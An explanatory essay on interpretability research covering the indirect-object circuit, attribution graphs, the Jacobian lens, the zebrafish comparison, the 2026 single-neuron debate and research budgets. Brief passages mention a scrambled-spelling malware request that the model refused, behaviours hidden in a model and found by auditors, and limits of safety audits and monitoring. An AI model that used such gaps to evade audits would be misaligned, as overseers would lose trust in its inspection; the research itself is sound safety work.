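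GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary", the indirect object. In November 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues explained this behaviour with a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others carry this information to the end of the text, where it steers a third group of heads away from "John", so that they copy "Mary". When the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the model kept about 87 per cent of the normal difference in score between the two names.

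The explanation was incomplete. In the team's strictest test, removing some heads from both the circuit and the full model made the two behave differently. In 2024 Jatin Nainani and colleagues found that the circuit still worked on sentences that repeat both names, where the published algorithm should fail. Joseph Miller and colleagues showed the same year that a circuit's score can depend heavily on small choices about how to ablate the rest of the model. Even so, one complaint in 2024 was that this was still the most interesting circuit anyone had found in a language model.

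### How to build an attribution graph

Attention heads are a coarse unit, because one head can do many unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses features instead. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features caused other features to activate, and which caused the output, on a single prompt.

The researchers begin by training a kind of transcoder as a substitute for the model's layers of neurons. If xₗ is the list of numbers entering layer l, the feature values at that layer are

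aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ),

where the table Eₗ determines what each feature responds to and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The predicted output of the layer's neurons is

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ,

where the table Dₖₗ holds the effects of layer k's features on layer l. A feature can therefore contribute to every later layer as well as its own. This keeps the graphs short. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, and the new design reduced it to features in a single layer.

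Replacing the neurons' real outputs with these predictions gives a "replacement model". Ameisen and colleagues tested one with 10 million features, built for an 18-layer research model. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of prompts. The test was fairly hard, because it included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

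Because the replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. At every layer and position, they measure the gap between the predicted and real outputs and add it back as a separate "error node". They also reuse the original's attention patterns for that prompt. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but their influence shows how much of the computation the features miss. In one representative graph from the research model, 61 per cent of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt and the rest to error nodes.

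With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The direct effect of feature s on feature t is

Aₛₜ = aₛwₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the combined strength of all the direct routes between them. A feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the other's input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore whether connections are positive or negative, and scale those entering each node to add up to 1. To find a feature's influence on the answer, they multiply the connections along each path and add the results. For example, a feature for Texas might supply 30 per cent of the answer's input directly, and 60 per cent of the input to a second feature that supplies half of the answer's input. The Texas feature's total influence is then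 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and about one in 500 connections. Someone then manually groups the remaining features by role.

The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in that model and check whether other features, and the answer, change as the graph predicts.

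### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

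In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city. Both the Texas and the capital-city features then activate features that favour the word "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin, a shortcut that operates alongside the two-step route through Texas.

When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with words that were not capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than an ordinary ablation because the hypothesis predicted a particular new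 answer, not just a worse one.

### Planning a rhyme

The team also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had expected to show that the model did not plan ahead and chose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

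The team found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The intervention had no effect at any other position. The "rabbit" features also influenced words in the middle of the line, such as "like". In a random sample of 25 poems, the team added features for either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time.

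Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the replacement model may lack the relevant features. But as with induction heads, access to the weights helped the researchers come up with an idea as well as test one, and this time the idea contradicted what they had expected.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A practiced reader could usually get the overall picture from a graph in one to two hours, but needed more time for the tests. Anthropic estimated that the work took a few hours per prompt, for prompts of only tens of words.

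Many of the failures involve attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why any attention head attended to it. Researchers had explained this kind of copying with induction heads in 2021, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that the new method was a step backwards in this respect. The method also could not show how the model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question.

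Errors can hide the computation too. When someone used deliberately scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, it refused. The team could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. In other cases the features were too specific. The team wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve.

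The corrected replacement may also reach the right output by a different route from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes to both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in exactly the same direction), but the differences grew substantially over more layers. A graph can therefore be right about the main steps but wrong about many details.

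The team had a rare chance to check their labels in arithmetic, because they could test a feature on every sum of two numbers below 100. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the size of the answer along one path and works out its last digit along another. The test showed that one feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, though the researchers had concluded from ordinary text that it meant "the sum ends in 5". They expected such mistakes to be worse for vaguer concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal. Lindsey and colleagues warned that a safety audit based on these graphs would be very likely to miss important computations.

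### Attention, longer prompts and automation

Features contribute to both the query and the key in an attention head, so researchers can divide the head's score for two positions into contributions from pairs of features. If 100 features are active at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs for those two positions. In July 2025 Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic added this breakdown to attribution graphs and applied it to induction and multiple-choice questions. It explained part of the attention behavior that earlier graphs had left unexplained, but gave researchers more to read.

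In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library that let other researchers use the basic method on models with open weights. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports that the library works on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

Automating the human work has been harder. Ameisen and colleagues generally found people's labels for features more reliable than automatic ones, and no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes an attempt to automate how a graph is read. Its evidence comes from short factual prompts to a model with 2 billion parameters, and the paper does not claim that the method works on long chains of reasoning.

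Programs that search for circuits automatically also had trouble with varied text. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that existing programs treated each part of the model as equally relevant at every position. A head that matters only at the second mention of a name would get a score that mixed its effect there with its effects elsewhere. To fix this, they used a language model to mark the stretches of text that play the same role in different examples. This gave smaller circuits for the same accuracy, but it requires many examples of one task, whereas an attribution graph needs only one prompt.

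### Reading unspoken words

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a method that gives less detail but is much easier to apply. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations h affects the model's final activations at the same position and all later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 pieces of text:

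J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

To read a new activation, they multiply it by J and then by the table that turns the model's final activations into word scores. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one context.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. This repeated the Dallas experiment without training millions of features. Across 50 two-step questions, with a substitute chosen at random from the same category, the answer changed as predicted 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

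The lens also showed the order of steps. While Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successively later layers. The rhyme result held up in Sonnet 4.5 too. The model had planned to end a line with "coming fight". When the team replaced "fight" with "light" in its activations, the word before it changed too, and the model wrote "morning light".

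Gurnee and colleagues compare these word-like representations to the global workspace, a neuroscientific theory of conscious access. In that theory, the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once, so a person can report and reason with it. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. As evidence for the comparison, they report that the representations never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, but suppressing them across enough layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. The model could still classify sentences and answer simple factual questions.

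To check whether the lens had identified the part of the activity that matters, the team used another method to find the direction for each unspoken step. They then split each direction into two parts. The first, usually 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, could be built from a few of the lens's directions. Swapping this part changed the answer as predicted on 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the team also stopped the concept from re-entering the first part in later layers.

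The lens covers only concepts that the model can express in one token, and its readings in the first third of the layers are mostly noise. It also misses computations that do not pass through the representations it reads. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, but the character count appeared in the lens only when the team asked for it or asked a question that depended on it. The lens shows that "spider" is present and interventions show that it matters, but neither shows how the model got from "spins webs" to "spider".

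Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, discussed the work with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June 2026. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes how Anthropic's report changed during those weeks, partly in response to their questions, and marks the passages that discuss findings made after the commentary's first draft. Researchers working with animals could rarely answer a colleague's questions with new results that quickly.

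### From moving scenes to swimming in the zebrafish

Neuroscientists have traced comparable paths in the zebrafish larva, which is transparent and has roughly 100,000 neurons. When the scene around it moves, the larva turns and swims in the same direction, which helps it hold its place in a current. In 2008 Michael Orger and colleagues used a laser to destroy a small group of cells on one side of the brain that send signals to the spinal cord. The fish then mostly stopped turning towards that side when the scene moved, but could still swim forwards. By 2013 Misha Ahrens and colleagues could record more than 80 per cent of a larva's neurons, scanning the whole brain about once every 1.3 seconds.

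In 2016 Eva Naumann and colleagues gave an account of the whole route from eye to movement in fish. They showed each eye its own moving pattern, recorded activity across the brain and built a simulation of the circuit. In their account, the brain combines signals from the two eyes in stages, beginning in a visual area called the pretectum. Inhibition between the two halves of the brain sharpens the signal for direction. Cells further along separate this signal into commands for turning and for swimming forwards, so the fish can do either or both.

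This explanation covers more cases than the Dallas graph does. It applies to many combinations of patterns and to zebrafish larvae in general, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt, and a slightly different sentence needs a new graph. The fish team also knew in advance which behaviour the circuit had to explain, much like the researchers who studied the fly's compass. But they had to infer how groups of cells influence each other mainly from the cells' responses, while Lindsey and colleagues could calculate each connection in the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues could also run a more exact test, in which they swapped one intermediate step for another and got the specific word they had predicted.

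The fish's behaviour is far simpler than answering a question about state capitals, and neuroscientists have not traced a path for anything like the latter. But a larva hatched today has essentially the same brain as those Orger studied in 2008, so they have been able to build on the 2016 account. In 2020, two groups found cells in the fish's hindbrain that add up evidence over several seconds when the motion is hard to see.

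### Keeping up with new models

Language models are replaced quickly, but interpretability researchers now study new ones much sooner after release. GPT-2 small was almost four years old when Kevin Wang and colleagues published their circuit. Claude 3.5 Haiku was five months old when Lindsey and colleagues published theirs, and Opus 4.6, the newest model in the workspace paper, was about five months old when that paper came out.

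Finding features takes even less time. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, reported features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a month after its release. One kind of feature responded to eyes in written descriptions, in faces made of typed characters and in the code for drawings. Suppressing a feature for "smile" made the model draw a frown. The researchers had not yet investigated the circuits that activate these features.

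Explaining a larger model in the same detail takes much more work. Ameisen and colleagues used 10 million features for the 18-layer research model, with a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent and 88 features active on a typical token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million features, but the error rose to 21.7 per cent and the number of active features to 235. The larger model's graphs therefore contained more to read and omitted more of its computation.

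Computing time can also rise faster than model size. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a replacement for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, they estimated 3,844 hours, 18 times as long for a model four and a half times as large. Part of the increase comes from using more features and training text, because they judged that the larger model needed both.

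Human time may be the tighter limit. Models now often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. At two hours for every 30 words, tracing 3,000 words would take 200 hours if the work grew in proportion to length. It could grow faster, because each new word can depend on all the words before it. The Jacobian lens avoids most of this work because researchers compute it once for each model and can then apply it to text of any length. However, it gives a list of words at each position rather than the chain of causes that an attribution graph would give.

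## The 2026 return to single neurons

Most researchers gave up on reading a language model's own neurons, so they have to train a second network with millions of features before they can draw an attribution graph. Nick Cammarata helped persuade the field to give up, but in October 2026 his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that he and others had misread the classic evidence that networks store features in superposition. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In* and the curve detector papers, and in 2023 he started OpenAI's project to describe neurons automatically. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He calls the essay informal and its argument a working hypothesis, but within about six weeks other researchers, including some of his colleagues, had published more systematic tests.

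### The cat-and-car neuron

InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55 responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* used it in 2020 as a clear example of a neuron that mixes unrelated things, and introductions to the subject repeated the point. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* says that, as far as anyone can tell, cats and cars share no underlying feature and the neuron happened to come to respond to both.

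Cammarata now thinks cats and cars share a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. The pool table is the most useful example because a neuron that had learned cats and cars separately would not be expected to respond to it. Two weeks after publishing the essay, Cammarata revised it to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

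Even a neuron that did mix unrelated things would not have proved superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one explanation for a neuron responding to several things. Two features could lie at right angles to each other, and so not overlap, but point halfway between two neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both features.

More direct evidence came from a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. It seemed to spread a car feature over several neurons that otherwise detect dogs, and the two researchers thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of nobody who has published another.

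### InceptionV1 retrained

A few reinterpreted examples are weak evidence about the rest of a network, so Cammarata trained InceptionV1 again. In the original, he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He thinks that flaws in the architecture made the later layers overflow, and that weak tools made them look even less coherent. He kept the network's size and training data but made changes that designers have since adopted to help deep networks learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the new version's last layer are easy to interpret.

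He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has separate neurons for specific cars. If networks use superposition when they run short of neurons, the smallest versions should instead have had the most arbitrary mixtures. This is better evidence than the V shape because the two explanations predict different results.

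A readable new network does not show that the old one was readable, so Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed its least legible neurons through training. The deep layers still came out messy, but he found that these neurons had spread into closely related features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reached a result less favourable to neurons in AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Explanations based on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, were more complete and easier to understand than those based on neurons. AlexNet's age may be the reason, and running the same comparison on Cammarata's retrained networks would test that.

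### How a neuron acquires several meanings

Cammarata calls this spreading recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated. Cammarata and his co-authors described the idea in a 2021 paper, before he had watched neurons develop during training.

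*I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes another case from later in the essay. A neuron in a frontier model fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses written in base64. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them, and the Bengali turned out to fit as well.

This kind of explanation is risky because a determined person can connect almost anything. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, makes up a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then links them by saying that all are made in Italy. A link found after the fact is weak evidence until it predicts how the neuron responds to something new. Watching a neuron grow is a partial safeguard, because if the explanation is right, the branches should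 appear in an order that fits it.

### From 1.7 per cent to 90 per cent

OpenAI's 2023 project had set a demanding standard for describing a neuron. GPT-4 read passages that activated the neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The project applied this method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's largest model of 2019. Explanations for 5,203 neurons (1.7 per cent) scored above 0.7 on the project's most generous measure.

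Cammarata's headline figure in 2026 came from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He estimated that roughly 90 per cent of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He counted poles because a neuron in a model of this kind multiplies two numbers:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

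Here x is the list of numbers entering the layer, and g and u are two sets of weights. The first factor works as a gate. If g·x is 3 and u·x is −2, the activation is about −5.7. If g·x is −3 and u·x is still −2, the gate is nearly shut and the activation is about 0.3. A neuron can therefore be strongly positive on one kind of text and strongly negative on another, and Cammarata treated these as two poles with separate functions.

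| Audit | What the researchers examined | What counted as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | All 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL | A description that predicts activations well | 1.7% |
| 2026 | 500 random neurons in GPT-2 XL | One main meaning | about 70% |
| 2026 | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | One main job | about 90% |

The model, the tools and the definition of success had all changed, so the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures cannot be compared directly, as thezvi also warned. Counting poles rather than neurons also raises the later figure, because a neuron with one meaning on each side counts as two successes, while a stricter count would record one neuron with two meanings.

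The definition of what counts as one main job matters most. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. By his standard it has one main job, but the description "the Titanic" would wrongly predict no activation on a passage about steam engines, which would lower the description's score under the 2023 method. He acknowledges that the percentage depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. He removed the number from a draft but restored it because early readers felt lost without one.

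His re-audit of GPT-2 XL is a closer comparison because it uses the same model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he used modern AI tools and judged about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons to have just one main meaning. With a sample of that size, chance could shift the figure by about four percentage points either way, far less than the gap from 1.7 per cent. But the re-audit changed both the tools and the standard. Scoring the new descriptions by the 2023 method would show how much of the improvement came from each.

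Some of it certainly came from tools. *NeuronScope* (2026) identifies two faults in earlier automatic methods. They gave each neuron a single description, which was too vague when the neuron responded to several patterns, and they didn't check that description against the activations. *NeuronScope* uses several AI agents that repeatedly revise descriptions based on such checks. Cammarata found a different fault when studying the Titanic neuron. His tool had listed some unrelated functions for it, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come. The tool missed this because it used only earlier text.

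### Descriptions put to the test

On 10 November Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts.

They first tested how many neurons matter at any one moment. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations among the chosen experts' neurons in each layer and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by 2.9 per cent. If a neuron's weak activations have so little effect, a description that covers only the strong ones may be good enough. This would answer part of the objection about the Titanic neuron, though small effects can still add up in a long calculation.

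The team then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A second model used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the comparison passages were random text. This comparison is easy because most random passages have nothing to do with a given neuron. How often the neuron fires also matters. Suppose it fires in one passage in 1,000, and the second model is right about 95 per cent of passages of both kinds. In 100,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so the neuron would fire in only about 2 per cent of the flagged passages.

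In a harder test, called simulation, the researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model had guessed token by token from the neuron's description. In passages where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. Descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The Circuits team had done something similar with drawn curves.

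The simulation replaced one neuron's activity at a time, so it did not test what would happen if descriptions replaced the activity of a whole layer, where errors could build up. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons are polysemantic. Most neurons had either a single role or one overwhelmingly important role, and those with several roles had only a few.

Other researchers had returned to neurons before Goodfire did. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons to trace circuits. This method doesn't need the replacement model or error nodes of Anthropic's attribution graphs, because neurons are part of the original model and nothing has to be reconstructed.

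### What a neuron adds to the output

Most descriptions of neurons cover what makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic (2026), examines what neurons do once they have fired. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its own activation, to the model's activations. Shone and Dunlap translated these lists into words with the Jacobian lens, the method Gurnee and colleagues had used to find unspoken words.

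One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards "John" both on a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron seems to respond to unrelated topics. An automatic description written in 2024 from the neuron's inputs did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions, for instance when it is positive and when it is negative. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. Facts were still spread across neurons, since they usually had to change many before the model got a fact wrong, but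 those neurons mostly represented related concepts.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had fallen short of trained classifiers in much the same way. Neurons did better at steering, where they changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model through further training. Unlike autoencoders and classifiers, neurons need no additional training.

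### Loose criteria and incomplete guarantees

Some reactions to the essay were ecstatic. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember it as a major moment in the history of science. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought Cammarata's standard for a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him.

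Part of this disagreement is about what counts as having one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several tests that researchers use. They may ask whether the inputs that activate a unit are coherent, whether it reliably detects a particular concept, whether a short description fits it, whether it plays a single causal role, or whether it can be split into smaller parts. A unit can pass one test and fail another. The "John" neuron has one causal role, but its inputs have little in common apart from the answer. The V-shape neuron has a short description but would be a poor detector of cats.

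Nanda's other objection would stand even if everyone agreed on a definition. He argues that researchers may be able to explain some of what a neuron does, but will find it hard to guarantee that the explanation is complete. For example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. In 2026 researchers mostly tested neurons one at a time, as Jonas and Kording had tested transistors, and neither approach covers combinations. Cammarata expects this problem to fade, because each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing. On that view a whole network may be easier to understand than a chosen part of it, but he calls the most optimistic version of this highly speculative.

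Readable neurons also don't rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. Each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons adds its own direction to the same list of 1,600 numbers, so the neurons' outputs must overlap even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

### More neurons for each token

Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) studied 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent.

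Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. The number needed for each token still grew about twentyfold, from roughly 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons (about 1.33 million, compared with about 37,000). To keep the number at 14,000, the share would have had to fall to about 1 per cent.

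The number of neurons needed also rose in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models, but less steeply: about sixfold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite. These families covered narrower size ranges. In Gemma 3, the number grew more slowly than the parameter count, which rose a hundredfold.

The study also qualified Goodfire's figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a "shared expert" that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. Under their rule, the model kept 7.8 per cent of the active neurons in the chosen experts, but about 18 per cent of all active neurons when the shared expert was included. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share the model needed to 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the router sorts tokens before the neurons receive them. inneratom-ai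 had not yet checked whether this was true of Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

These measurements show how much there would be to read, not whether the neurons have clear meanings, which inneratom-ai plans to test in a separate labelling study. At one second per neuron, reading 286,000 descriptions would take more than three days for a single token. A researcher who wants to explain one answer can ignore most of those neurons, as people do when they prune an attribution graph, but one who wants to be sure that nothing else is going on can't. The study therefore gives more reason for Nanda's worry about guarantees.

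### Six years with the weights open

Anyone could have found the V shape at any time after 2020, because the weights of InceptionV1 and the images that activated the neuron were public. Cammarata had seen those images hundreds of times and studied the network for thousands of hours. He told MIT Technology Review that when he finally asked what single thing the images might have in common, he saw the answer in about five seconds.

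The rest of his case did need things that researchers lacked in 2020, including better architectures, larger language models and AI agents that can run experiments on many neurons. But the accepted explanation also discouraged people from looking. If a network combines features arbitrarily, there is no point in asking why two of them share a neuron, and it makes sense to train an autoencoder instead. In neuroscience, the experiments needed to settle whether inhibition creates orientation tuning were so hard that physiologists argued about it for two decades. The experiment on the artificial network was trivial, but the mistake, if it was one, still lasted more than six years.

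David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks at Northeastern University, says in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that neuroscientists can spend five years looking at a handful of neurons, while computer scientists can look at billions of signals within minutes but then struggle to make sense of them. Once someone proposes a new interpretation, though, access to the weights makes it quick to check. For example, inneratom-ai's study of 23 models appeared 18 days after the paper it tested.

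The new evidence has not led every team to resume the search for complete explanations. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had spent the past year moving away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people need other ways to monitor them soon.

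Recent work on the brain points away from single neurons. UA.News' *Most neurons in the mouse cortex found to be versatile* reports that researchers at Columbia University compared recordings from 43 areas of the cortex in mice doing the same task. Most neurons responded to several kinds of information, though specialised ones were more common in the areas that first receive signals from the senses. If Cammarata's estimate holds up, a typical neuron in a large language model may be easier to describe than a typical cell in the cortex, and some of interpretability's progress would be due to the networks themselves rather than to researchers' access to them. But the cells may be less mixed than they look. A mouse neuron that responds to both a colour and a shape might have a single role that nobody has thought of, and physiologists cannot search through billions of inputs to find it.

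## What each field has spent, and what besides access explains the pace

Nora Belrose argued that people can analyse artificial networks at essentially no cost, and Quintin Pope listed low cost among the advantages of AIs as research subjects. If they are right, interpretability should have produced more understanding per dollar than neuroscience. This is hard to check because governments publish what they spend on brain research, but most interpretability budgets are inside private companies.

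### Public money for brain research

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has run the BRAIN Initiative since 2014. Its yearly budget grew from $100 million at launch to about $680 million in 2023, according to The Transmitter's *Establishing a baseline*. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* shows that it then fell to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. The 2026 budget was $429 million, according to The Transmitter, including $195 million from a law that provides nothing after 2026. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million for 2027 to make up the loss.

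The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Why is The BRAIN Initiative® needed?* gives an official total of about $1.3 billion through 2019. Genetic Literacy Project's later *What's next for the Human Genome Project* put spending at $2.4 billion and projected $5 billion by 2026. If the $2.4 billion covers the years to 2021, adding the next five budgets gives about $4.9 billion.

The European Union's Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and set out to understand the brain by modelling it in a computer. It was initially pledged €1 billion but received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Science Times (2023). Its *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023) lists more than 500 researchers and 2,500 publications. According to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, a panel of independent experts judged the results very favourably, but EBRAINS has an interest in that verdict because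 it is the research infrastructure the project built. The project's best-known product is an atlas of the human brain rather than an explanation of how the brain computes.

Much of this money paid for tools, atlases and medical research. In *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience*, Bader, Bingham and colleagues report that BRAIN spent about $1 billion over ten years on research into how circuits produce behaviour. The four main types of grant they analysed cost $748 million and had produced about 1,700 papers by 2023, or roughly $440,000 per paper. Some grants were still running, and some papers were counted under more than one type. Papers are a poor measure of understanding, but the figure gives a rough price for an experimental study.

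### The price of a wiring diagram

Neuroscientists have to pay to map a brain's wiring cell by cell, which isn't necessary for an artificial network whose weights are available. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices, or about $5 million for all 302 neurons. Recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron, because software now does most of the work of tracing neurons.

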